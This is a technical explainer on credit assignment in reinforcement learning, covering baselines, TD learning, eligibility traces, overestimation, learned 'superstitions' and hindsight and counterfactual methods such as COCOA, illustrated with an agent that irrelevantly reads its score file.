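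The danger is greatest with natural policy gradient, which divides the step by the probability of the sampled action. Suppose an agent always succeeds, starts with a reading rate of 0.5 and learns with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If it reads its score file in the first episode, the logit rises by 1/0.5 = 2 and the reading rate rises to 0.88. A second read adds 1.14 to the logit and raises the rate to 0.96. Each further read adds more than 1, whereas the steps would shrink towards zero under plain REINFORCE, so the chance of skipping the file falls exponentially with the number of reads. After the first accidental read, there is an 82% chance that the agent will read the file in every later episode. With a baseline of 1, every update would be zero and the reading rate would stay at 0.5.

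To separate this effect from variance, Chung and colleagues used three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, which the agent initially chose with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.88. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so updates are equally noisy with baselines ½ above and ½ below the minimum-variance value. With the higher baseline, the agent ended up choosing the best option in all 15 runs of natural policy gradient. With the lower baseline, it settled on an option sooner, and in some runs that was the second-best option.

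Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended at the second-best option. The researchers proved that this can happen with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best option with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can be lower than the second-best reward, in which case trying the second-best option makes the policy more likely to choose it again. A baseline between the two highest rewards reinforces only the best option, but setting it there requires knowing those rewards.

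A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the most valuable goal in the furthest room. Lower baselines made the policy settle sooner, and with the lowest the agent got stuck without reaching any goal. The agent earned more with higher baselines, although its policies did not fully converge. Every update used exact action values, which rules out critic error as the cause.

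### How a value baseline prevents premature commitment

Mei and colleagues introduced the committal rate in 2021 to measure how quickly an algorithm commits to an action. Suppose the agent happens to choose action a in every episode, and let πₜ(a) be the action's probability after t updates. The committal rate is

κ = sup{k ≥ 0 : tᵏ × [1 − πₜ(a)] stays bounded as t → ∞}

The probability left for all other actions shrinks roughly like 1/t^κ. The chance that the agent never tries any of them is the product of πₜ(a) over all steps t. This product is zero if the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t or more slowly, and positive if it shrinks like a higher power of 1/t. An algorithm that is certain to reach the best action must therefore have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse action. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite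 rate.

A low rate does not guarantee that an algorithm reaches the best action, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of 0. But *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if it uses the state value as its baseline. After t updates, its expected shortfall in reward is at most a constant divided by t.

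Suppose the policy chooses an inferior action almost every time. The state value is then almost equal to that action's reward, so R − V is close to zero and choosing the action again barely reinforces it. Subtracting the baseline thus lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1, and the agent eventually tries something better. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the result.

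"Eventually" may mean a very long time. In one of their simulations, the best of 20 options had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, with very noisy rewards. The agent started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best option and took about 8 million updates to escape it.

### Where the theorems apply

Chung and colleagues prove their results about committing to a worse option for natural policy gradient on a single repeated choice with fixed rewards. The analysis of committal rates also assumes fixed rewards. The convergence theorem for value baselines covers noisy rewards, and a version of it covers finite problems with several states. The theorem requires the true state value, and the version for several states also requires the true action values and a nonzero probability of starting in every state. With noisy rewards, the learning rate also depends on the true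 expected rewards. Mei, Zhong and colleagues call the baseline unrealistic for this reason. None of these theorems covers a neural-network policy with a learned critic.

When an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, plain policy gradient finds the best option even without a baseline. Mei, Zhong and colleagues found that adding a baseline improves only the constants in their bound. However, Tor Lattimore writes in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) that only the case of two options is properly understood.

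Most of these results also exclude ties for the best action. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) allows ties, but its theorem bounds the reward the agent loses while learning and does not show which of the tied actions the agent will end up preferring.

Even with an exact gradient, a policy can increasingly favor one of two equally good actions. Suppose an agent chooses once among three options: read the score file and attempt the task (probability 0.5), attempt it without reading (0.25), or give up (0.25). Either kind of attempt succeeds half the time, so V = 0.375 and both attempts have an advantage of 0.125. The exact gradient for each option's parameter is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0625 for attempting with reading and 0.031 for attempting without. Attempting with reading was already twice as likely as attempting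 without, and the update increases that ratio.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues argue that the more probable of two tied actions eventually dominates, but their argument covers only exact updates. No baseline can prevent this, because baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged. This dominance does not occur in the original example, where reading is a separate choice with its own parameter.

### Actions that come before a surprise

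Even a perfect critic removes only the predictable part of the return. Suppose a coin toss at step 5 of a ten-step episode determines whether the agent will succeed. The critic predicts q before the toss and either 1 or 0 afterwards. If the agent reads its score file at step 7, the critic's prediction already equals the return R, so reading the file gets no credit. If the agent reads it at step 3, reading gets a credit of λ²(R − q), which is about 0.9 × (R − q) at λ = 0.95. A constant baseline of q, applied to the whole return, would give R − q in both cases.

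The same happens when the agent causes the surprise itself. Suppose the chance of success is 1% until the agent finds the solution at step 5. With λ = 0.95, the action that found it correctly gets a credit of 0.99, but irrelevant actions at steps 4 and 1 still get 0.94 and 0.81. The credits for irrelevant actions cancel over enough episodes, but an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has few successes to average over. Removing these credits from a single episode would require a baseline that also uses later events the action did not influence.

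## How temporal-difference learning misplaces credit

A critic learns its forecasts from experience, usually by temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD algorithm corrects each forecast using the next one, without waiting for the episode to end. Some agents have no separate policy and choose the action with the highest learned value. An error in one state's value can then misplace credit for every action that leads to that state.

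### From the reward backwards

The simplest algorithm, TD(0), moves V(s) by a fraction α of the TD error, the bracketed term below, in which s′ is the state that follows s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

An agent that chooses by value needs a value for each action. Two standard algorithms learn these in almost the same way:

- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]
- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

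Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that the agent takes next, even if the agent takes it only to explore. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Both methods correct one estimate with another, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose every episode passes through the same three states and ends with a reward of 1. With no discounting, α = 0.5 and all values starting at 0, TD(0) produces these estimates:

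| After episode | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first reward changes only the last state's value, because all the earlier TD errors are zero. Value then moves back one state per episode. A state ten steps before the last one keeps its initial value until the eleventh success, even if the agent made its only important choice there.

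Under REINFORCE, each success after reading the score file further raises the logit for reading. TD learning instead estimates an average, so a success moves the value of reading towards 1 and a failure moves it back towards 0. If the agent keeps trying both options, the values of reading and not reading both end up near the success rate q.

### Credit by recency

Eligibility traces speed up this backward movement. The algorithm TD(λ) keeps a number, called a trace, for each state. At every step, it multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the current state's trace, and then adds the product of α, the TD error and each state's trace to that state's value. Versions for action values keep a trace for each state-action pair.

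A TD error reaches an action taken i steps earlier with weight (γλ)ⁱ. Suppose γλ = 0.9 and an agent opens the correct one of two doors ten steps before a reward, then reads its score file one step before it. Reading the file gets a weight of 0.9 and opening the door gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the irrelevant action receives more than two and a half times as much credit as the one that led to the reward.

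Repeating an action can add to the error. If the agent takes the same action in the same state five times in a row, the trace for that state-action pair reaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. Pignatelli and colleagues describe replacing traces, which cap the trace instead of letting it accumulate.

Recency is only a rough guide to causation, but TD learning cannot easily do without it. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) gives an example in which credit is delayed by one step, so each state learns only from the TD error after its own. The example has two states and no rewards, so the correct values are zero. With γ = 0.9 and a 40% chance of staying in the same state, any difference between the two estimates grows by about 21% per update at a step size of 1. The first state usually learns from the second state's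 TD error. When the first state's value is too high, that error tends to be positive, because the second state often leads back to the first, and the update raises the first state's value further. The paper proves that such divergence cannot happen if the weight given to a TD error never increases with its delay.

Ordinary traces also credit only the sequence the agent followed. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) proposes crediting other sequences that could have led to the same state.

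### When a table corrects the error

The misplaced credit is temporary if the agent keeps its values in a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In the door example, suppose γ = 1, λ = 0.9, and the agent picks the correct door half the time. After enough episodes, every state behind the correct door has a value of 1. The reward then causes no TD error, so reading the score file gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 credit. The only remaining TD error comes when the agent opens the door and the forecast rises from 0.5 to 1, and opening the door gets the full weight of 1 for that error.

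*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives the conditions for this kind of convergence. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with α = 1/n on the nth try. With a constant step size, the values never settle. At α = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the value of an action that directly precedes the result keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

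In tabular learning, λ affects how quickly the value estimates converge and how noisy they are, but not the values they converge to. This is no longer guaranteed when the agent cannot distinguish every state or stops trying some actions.

### States that look alike

Temporal-difference learning can misplace credit when different states look the same to the agent, a problem called state aliasing. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent chooses between actions a and b, passes through a middle state that looks the same either way, and reaches an ending that depends on its choice. Suppose a leads to a reward of 1 and b to a reward of −1. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the middle state has an average value of 0. TD(0) uses that average to estimate the value of both actions, so neither appears better.

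If the agent chooses action *a* 80% of the time, the value of the middle state rises to 0.6, and both actions appear to be worth 0.6. The middle state now predicts reward only because the agent usually chooses *a*, which is an example of policy confounding.

Aliasing can also transfer credit from a useful action to an irrelevant one. In the earlier example, opening the test file raises the agent's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, and opening the score file doesn't help. Suppose the agent opens at most one file per episode, and its value estimate depends only on whether a file is open, not on which one. If it opens each equally often, the state with a file open is worth 0.5. Opening the score file then appears better than starting the task directly (0.5 versus 0.4) and as good as opening the test file. More episodes make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but don't correct this error.

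As in Generalized Advantage Estimation, a higher λ reduces this error but adds noise. At λ = 0.9, the estimated value of opening the score file is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41, and the estimated value of opening the tests is 0.59.

Harutyunyan and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments averaged over 100 runs. When the agent bootstrapped from a state in the middle of an aliased chain, it couldn't learn which first action was better. It could learn this from complete returns, but it performed worse when the researchers added random rewards along the way.

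### Values that spread to similar states

A neural network that learns values generalises between similar states, as a policy network does, so it can assign different values to equally good actions even when its training data contain no errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* with ten actions that had the same true value in any given state. They fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a sample of states, with the gap in the sample at a different place for each action.

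The estimated value curves for the actions differed, so at most states some actions appeared better than others. More flexible curves passed through all the sampled points but were less accurate between them. An agent using these estimates would prefer different actions in different regions, even though every true advantage was zero.

### The maximum in Q-learning

When several actions have the same true value, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value the agent has overestimated. Q-learning uses that highest estimate to update the previous action. If m actions have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by an average of

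ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

Because Q-learning updates toward the highest estimated value among the next actions, it can credit an irrelevant action for leading to many equally useless choices. Suppose an agent can start a task directly or first open a directory of ten log files and read one of them. No file helps, and the chance of success is always 0.5. If each file's estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly from -0.1 to 0.1, the highest estimate is about 0.58 on average, so Q-learning overrates opening the directory by about 0.08. Sarsa avoids this bias if the agent picks files at random, because the errors average out, but has the same bias if the agent always picks the file with the highest estimate.

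Overestimation, like other critic errors, misleads the agent only where it differs between actions. *ADDQ* (2025) argues that the bias decreases slowly, and bootstrapping passes these differences back to earlier actions.

Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two tables and trains them on separate experiences. To update the first table, the algorithm finds the action with the highest value in that table but takes its value from the second:

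Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α × [r + γQ₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in the next state. The second table's errors are independent of that choice, so in the directory example they average out and opening the directory gets a value of 0.5.

Van Hasselt shows that Double Q-learning can instead underestimate the value of the best action when the actions differ in value. If two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5 and the first table picks the worse one 30% of the time, the average estimate is 0.57 rather than 0.6. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that, with approximate updates, such underestimation can make the values settle at several points that are not optimal.

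Overestimation also occurs in large neural networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games, and in some games its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the network as the second estimate, was much more stable.

Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of its network, which shares many of the original's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of values, with some shared layers, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47, although values that are more accurate on average do not guarantee a better policy. Completely separate networks often underestimated values and improved the overall score less than partly shared ones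 did.

### Bad luck that the agent never corrects

An agent that avoids an action after a bad result stops collecting evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The agent discovers that it has overestimated an action because it keeps taking that action, but it may never discover that it has underestimated one.

Suppose an agent tries a task once after reading its score file and once without reading it, and from then on chooses the option with the higher average reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.5, there is a 25% chance that the agent fails after reading the file and succeeds without reading it. The average reward for reading is then 0. The average for not reading stays above 0 because it always includes that first success, so the agent never reads the file again.

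There is also a 25% chance of the reverse, in which case the agent reads the file in every episode. Its estimate for reading approaches the correct 0.5, but its estimate for not reading stays at 0. Anyone inspecting these values would conclude that the agent had learned that reading was essential.

The same bad luck can make the agent reject a useful action. If reading the file raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, there would still be a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the agent failed after reading it, succeeded without reading it, and never read it again, however many more episodes it trained for.

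Exploration gradually corrects the error. If the agent chooses at random in 10% of episodes, it takes the rejected option in about 5%, or 50 times in a thousand episodes. Fifty trials are enough to estimate a success rate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07.

Occasional trials remove the bias only gradually, as samples accumulate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative in 59% of cases. Ten more samples bring a first average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while one more sample brings a first average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3.

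Denrell and March point out that a learner that guards against the effect by giving up on actions more slowly after bad results will also persist longer with actions that really are bad.

### Ties become habits

Even accurate values can produce a fixed habit. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, even when two actions are equally good and their estimates differ only slightly. With estimates of 0.5001 for reading the score file and 0.5000 for not reading it, the agent reads the file every time. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, but when they are, the choice depends on a programming detail, such as which action comes first in a list.

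If reading had an advantage of exactly zero, a policy-gradient agent's reading rate would stay the same, whereas a greedy agent would always read or never read, except when it occasionally explored. Double Q-learning does not prevent this all-or-nothing behaviour, because the agent still has to choose one action. A consistent habit in a greedy agent is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour ever improved its reward.

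Discounting can break the tie, but only slightly. If reading takes one extra step and γ = 0.99, reading is worth 0.495 and not reading is worth 0.5. The agent would have to try an option about 10,000 times before the standard error of its estimate fell to 0.005, the difference between the two values.

Larger problems may have many equally good ways to reach the same result. Pignatelli and colleagues note that common algorithms stop exploring after finding a small subset of them. The ways an agent keeps may then depend on which ones it happened to find early.

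### "Superstition" in four video games

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) reported a habit in their agents that reminded them of Skinner's pigeons. They used Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, to train five agents on each of four games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. Each agent trained for five million frames. They then compared the agents' scores with those of six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their moves.

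In *DeceptiCoins*, the agent chooses between a nearby path with a few coins and a longer path with more, and cannot switch afterwards. In *Flower*, flowers are worth more if the agent lets them grow. In *WaferThinMints*, each of the first nine mints earns the agent a point, and the tenth kills it. The agents took the poorer path on the largest *DeceptiCoins* map and picked the flowers too early, but the researchers did not call these mistakes superstitious.

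They used that word for *Invest*. Here the agent collects coins and can give them to three bankers, who disappear and later return a larger sum:

| Banker | Points invested | Points returned | Delay in game ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

All five agents learned to invest only with the Green Banker, then run to a corner on the far right and wait there. When the banker reappeared, they ran back and repeated the cycle. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. They averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs but far below the best, which scored 190.

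Bontrager and colleagues suggest that an agent happened to wander off after investing, was in the corner when the payment arrived, and learned to go back there. When they repeated the training, the agent settled on a different place to wait, which is consistent with the habit having started by accident.

They also noticed that the walk to the corner took about as long as the banker took to return, so the agent may have been using the walk as a timer. This would explain why all five chose a far corner, since accidents alone should have produced more varied waiting places. A timer would also fit state aliasing. If the screen looks the same throughout the wait, an agent standing still cannot tell whether payment is near, but an agent crossing the board can judge by its position.

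The corner habit lowers the score by delaying the next investment, so it is not irrelevant to reward. Exact advantages would have favoured waiting beside the banker. The agents may rarely have tried this, which would be a failure of exploration, or they may have tried it but training gave it too little credit. The study's replays, scores and repeated training runs cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers did not report how often the agents waited beside the banker during training, or the critic's values for the two waiting places.

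The evidence of a credit problem is stronger for the other two bankers. Untrained agents ran into all three by accident and scored fairly well. As training went on, they stopped investing with Blue, then Red, then Green, in order from the longest delay to the shortest, and only later returned to Green. This order suggests that they learned from the immediate loss of points but failed to connect the later payment with the investment. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that once an agent's experience contains enough successes, any remaining failure comes from credit assignment, though nobody knows how many successes are enough. On that view, the agents made profitable investments in early play, but the algorithm gave those investments too little credit.

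An experimenter could test the corner habit by making the agents wait beside the Green Banker in randomly chosen training episodes. If they then stopped going to the corner, they had probably lacked experience of the better option. If they kept returning to it even after many quicker reinvestments, the cause would be how the algorithm assigned credit.

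## Hindsight and counterfactual credit assignment

REINFORCE gives every action in an episode the same credit, and eligibility traces give more credit to actions closer to the reward. Neither method assigns credit based on what each action led to. Later events in an episode often show which actions mattered. Several algorithms use this information during training, starting with Hindsight Credit Assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019.

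### The hindsight ratio

The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of an action before anyone knows what will follow. The hindsight distribution h(a|s, y) gives the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. Bayes' rule connects the two:

h(a|s, y) = π(a|s) × P(y|s, a) / P(y|s)

Here P(y|s, a) is the chance of reaching y after taking a, and P(y|s) is the chance of reaching y when the agent picks its action from the policy. Dividing both sides by π(a|s) gives

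h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s, a) / P(y|s)

The ratio is above 1 if the action makes y more likely and below 1 if it makes y less likely. If the action doesn't change the chance of reaching y, the two probabilities on the right are equal and the ratio is exactly 1.

The agent that reads its score file with probability p = 0.2 succeeds half the time whether or not it reads the file. Given a success, the probability that it read the file is still 0.2, so the ratio of this probability to the policy's is 1. If the agent opens the test file half the time, and opening it raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, then 60% of the successes follow an opening. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for opening the file and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for leaving it closed.

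Harutyunyan and colleagues use the ratio to weight rewards. If a reward r arrives k steps later in state y, action a gets a credit of

γᵏ × [h(a|s, y)/π(a|s) − 1] × r

The advantage of action a in state s is the average total of these credits over episodes that follow the policy from s, plus the action's immediate reward minus the policy's average immediate reward. A reward with a ratio of 1 adds nothing to the total credit.

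Each success now adds 0.2 to the credit for opening the test file and subtracts 0.2 from the credit for leaving it closed, whichever the agent did in that episode. Half the episodes succeed, so opening the file gets an average credit of 0.1, which is its true advantage (0.6 − 0.5).

For a choice with a single logit and one reward R at the end, the update simplifies to

change in logit = (h − p) × R

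where h is the hindsight probability of the action and p is its probability under the policy. For the score file h always equals p, so no episode changes the logit and an accidental habit cannot form. A perfect value baseline would still have moved the logit after every episode. Useful actions also become much easier to detect. For the test file, the noise equals the average update at a batch size of 49 under REINFORCE, 24 with a baseline of 0.5, and 1 with exact hindsight.

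### Conditioning on the return

Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that uses the return Z instead of a later state. The advantage is then the average, over episodes in which the agent took action a, of

[1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s, Z)] × Z

A success after opening the test file gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 0.17. Since 60% of these episodes succeed, the average credit is again 0.1. Reading the score file gets zero credit in every episode.

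This formula requires that every action can produce every return the agent might see. Suppose one action always returns 1, another always returns 0.5, and the agent picks each half the time. The return then identifies the action, so h is 1 in both cases and each action gets half its own return as credit, 0.5 and 0.25. The true advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. The average update has the right direction but is half as large as it should be.

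Both versions estimate h by training a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the state and either the later state or the return. This supervised learning task is usually easier than modelling the whole environment, since most problems have far fewer actions than states.

The original tests were small. In the previous section's task with identical-looking middle states, the state-conditional version could learn the value of the first action and handled random rewards along the way best. The return-conditional version did about as well as an ordinary actor-critic, because the random rewards were part of the return and the classifier had to learn their distribution too. In another task, two actions usually led to different states with overlapping rewards. Both versions beat the actor-critic when the agent could tell the states apart, but only the return-conditional version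 beat it when the agent could not.

### Why actions that leave a record attract credit

Reading the score file gets no credit in the state-conditional version only because the final state shows nothing except success or failure. Suppose the final state also includes an access log of the files the agent opened. After a success with reading, the log records that the agent read the file, so h = 1 and the ratio for reading is 1/p instead of 1, or 5 at p = 0.2. The logit changes by (1 − p) × R. After a success without reading, h = 0 and the logit changes by −p × R.

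These are exactly the REINFORCE updates. Neither the log nor reading the file affects the reward, yet adding the log restores all the accidental credit that hindsight had removed.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that this happens whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The ratio measures how much an action contributed to reaching one exact state, and if that state records the earlier actions, each of them was necessary to reach it. Meulemans et al. call these contributions spurious because the agent could have reached the same reward through a slightly different state.

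The credit still averages zero, so the log adds no bias, but it adds as much noise as REINFORCE has without a baseline.

A partial record has a smaller effect. Suppose the agent reads the file half the time and the log loses half its entries. An entry still means the agent read the file, but without one, the probability that it did falls to 1/3. The logit then changes by +1/2 or −1/6 after a success, and the variance is a third of REINFORCE's.

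Records of this kind are hard to avoid because a policy needs a detailed description of its situation to act well, and almost every action leaves some trace in a detailed enough description. Meulemans and colleagues expect the problem in environments with images, continuous measurements or hidden information. An agent that acts on its whole history, as a language model does with its transcript, has a complete record of its own actions. When only some actions leave traces, state-conditional hindsight protects only the traceless ones from drift, so opening, copying or editing a log would be among the least protected actions.

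### Asking about the reward instead of the state

Meulemans and colleagues' remedy is Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA). It replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u, which can be the size of the reward or a description of the object that produced it. The contribution coefficient of an action is

w(s, a, u) = P(u|s, a)/P(u|s) − 1 = h(a|s, u)/π(a|s) − 1

where the probabilities cover reaching u at any later time (strictly, they are expected numbers of occurrences). Choosing u to be the later state gives back the state-conditional method. If u is the reward, the access log no longer matters. Among episodes with a reward of 1, the share with reading is still p, so w = 0.

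COCOA's average update is correct if the coefficients are exact and u is fully predictive of the reward, meaning that once we know u, the earlier state and action carry no further information about the reward. Among the choices of u that meet this condition, less detailed ones give less noise:

reward ≤ intermediate description ≤ full state ≤ REINFORCE

Meulemans and colleagues proved this ordering for problems where only the last step has a reward and only the first choice is learned. They then checked it in randomly generated decision trees with rewards at every step, using exact coefficients. The state-conditional method was as noisy as REINFORCE when every path led to a different state, and became less noisy as more paths shared states. As u became more detailed, COCOA's noise rose gradually from the lowest level towards that of the state-conditional method.

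The extra noise arises because each episode passes through only one of the many states that yield the same reward. If u includes details of that state, the update makes those details more likely, but not the equally good alternatives. Updates from other episodes make other details more likely, and these differences cancel only on average.

### The key and the door

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a task in which the agent can pick up a key on the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and finally reaches a door. The key opens the door to a treasure. In the main experiment the key and the door were 100 steps apart, so the apples accounted for most of the variation in return.

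With exact coefficients, COCOA learned to take the key almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect action values. State-conditional hindsight barely improved on REINFORCE. The state shows whether the agent is holding the key, so the method credited or blamed the decision about the key for every apple that followed. The return-conditional version also did poorly, because its updates were biased even with an exact hindsight distribution.

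COCOA also learned fastest of the methods compared when neural networks had to estimate the coefficients, over 30 runs. Its performance held steady as the researchers moved the door further away, while the other methods got worse. A value estimate has to predict the apples and the treasure together, which is harder with more apples. A contribution coefficient concerns one reward at a time, so COCOA can learn that the key doesn't affect the apple rewards and ignore them.

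The size of a reward alone may not identify the object that produced it. The version of COCOA that used only reward size did noticeably worse when the researchers gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple. A version that described rewarding objects with features from a learned reward model still performed well.

The opposite problem arises when a reward is too distinctive. Suppose reading the score file takes an extra step, which carries a penalty of 0.001. A success now earns 0.999 with reading and 1 without, so one can tell from the reward whether the agent read the file. The coefficient for reading jumps from 0 to 1/p − 1, and this small penalty brings back almost all of REINFORCE's noise. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as slightly random, so that nearly equal rewards count as the same outcome.

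### Rewards that arrive at once

COCOA applies its coefficients only to rewards that arrive in a later step than the action. For a reward that arrives in the same step, it uses the REINFORCE update. If an agent happens to read its score file in the step when a random reward of 1 arrives, the update credits the whole reward to reading the file.

In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a choice between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. When the agent was equally likely to choose either action, COCOA's updates had a variance of 5.99. Also weighting immediate rewards by the hindsight ratio, a method the researchers call R-HCA, reduced the variance to 0.11. A single reward is weak evidence of which action the agent took, so the ratio stays near 1 and most of the noise disappears.

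The next experiment used a 50-step task in which only the first action matters, because it determines whether the last reward is 0.02 or −0.02. The reward at every other step is randomly 0.12 or −0.08. COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA even when both had exact hindsight. With learned hindsight, R-HCA again learned fastest. COCOA still beat an actor-critic with several settings of λ, but state-conditional hindsight did not.

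With exact hindsight, R-HCA is provably no noisier than COCOA for single-step choices and for episodes with a reward only at the end. In other problems R-HCA can be noisier, because the noise in COCOA's immediate-reward term sometimes offsets noise in later rewards.

A further experiment separated the effects of delay and noise. An agent moved a paddle to catch a fruit that fell for 39 steps, but the paddle froze after a set number of steps. Every step before the last also paid a random reward of plus or minus a fixed amount:

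| Random reward | Paddle freezes after 4 steps | Paddle never freezes early |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.5 | R-HCA learns well, actor-critic almost entirely fails | Actor-critic is competitive with R-HCA |
| ±0.5 | Hindsight has little or no advantage | Actor-critic is better |

In the low-noise condition, the actor-critic performed best at nearly all freezing times. It also did far better in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with frequent informative rewards. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the classifier struggles to identify the responsible action in this task because the rewards mix speed, tilt and leg contact. Reward-based hindsight is therefore most useful when a long stretch of irrelevant reward separates an action from its result.

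### What a wrong hindsight model does

The hindsight ratio removes accidental credit only if the classifier is accurate. Suppose the agent reads its score file with probability 0.2 and the classifier predicts 0.25 after a success. Each success then raises the logit for reading the file by 0.05 under the formula (h − p) × R, whether or not the agent read the file in that episode. Collecting more episodes repeats the error, as it does with a faulty critic.

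The classifier also has to be updated as the policy changes, because h depends on the policy. If it learned its prediction when the agent read the file 30% of the time, each success raises the logit by 0.1 once the rate has fallen to 20%, or lowers it by 0.1 once the rate has risen to 40%. For an irrelevant action, an outdated classifier moves the policy back towards its earlier behaviour, which could preserve a habit that other updates were removing.

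Meulemans and colleagues therefore give the classifier the policy's current logits as an input. Ramesh and colleagues use a classifier that mixes its own prediction with the current policy. If it relies entirely on the policy, the ratio is 1 and no action gets credit, so a poorly trained classifier of this kind can err towards omitting real credit rather than adding spurious credit. Even so, the classifier can learn only from recent episodes, and if u is the reward, only from steps that lead to a reward.

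Some bias may be worth accepting. In the key-to-door task, COCOA's updates had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the alternatives even when its coefficients were considerably wrong. The rewards from apples in this task were very noisy, however, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### Baselines that include luck

An ordinary baseline uses only information the agent could have had before acting. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adds information from later in the episode to the baseline. In its example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her teammate Megan, a stranger, turns out to be excellent. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, Alice's baseline before the game was about 0, so each of her mistakes gets a credit of about 1. If the baseline also accounts for Megan's skill, which Alice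 learned only by playing, it is close to 1 and the mistakes get almost no credit.

The algorithm subtracts a baseline V(s, Φ) from the return, where V(s, Φ) is the expected return given the state s and a summary Φ of what happened later. If Φ is independent of the agent's action in that state, the average update stays correct and the advantage estimates are no noisier than with an ordinary baseline.

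This removes the accidental credit that remains even with a perfect critic. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides the episode's outcome after the agent has read its score file. The toss is independent of the reading, so it can go into Φ. The baseline then equals the return, and reading the file gets no credit. When the algorithm credits an action, it can also treat the agent's later actions as luck, provided the earlier action didn't affect them. But an action can't go into the baseline used for its own credit, so each step needs its own Φ.

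If Φ reveals the action, the baseline can subtract credit that the action earned. Suppose Φ shows whether the agent opened the useful test file. The baseline is 0.6 when it did and 0.4 when it didn't, so both options get zero credit on average and the agent never learns to prefer opening the file. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent in effect treats every result as chance.

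A leak can also create spurious credit. Suppose an agent reads its score file half the time and succeeds half the time whether or not it reads, and Φ flags only the episodes in which it read the file and then failed. The baseline is 0 for flagged episodes and 2/3 for the rest, so a failure has an advantage of 0 after reading and −2/3 without reading. Every success has an advantage of 1/3. With a step size of 1, the logit for reading rises by an average of 0.083 per episode, more than three times the bias that the faulty critic caused at λ = 0.

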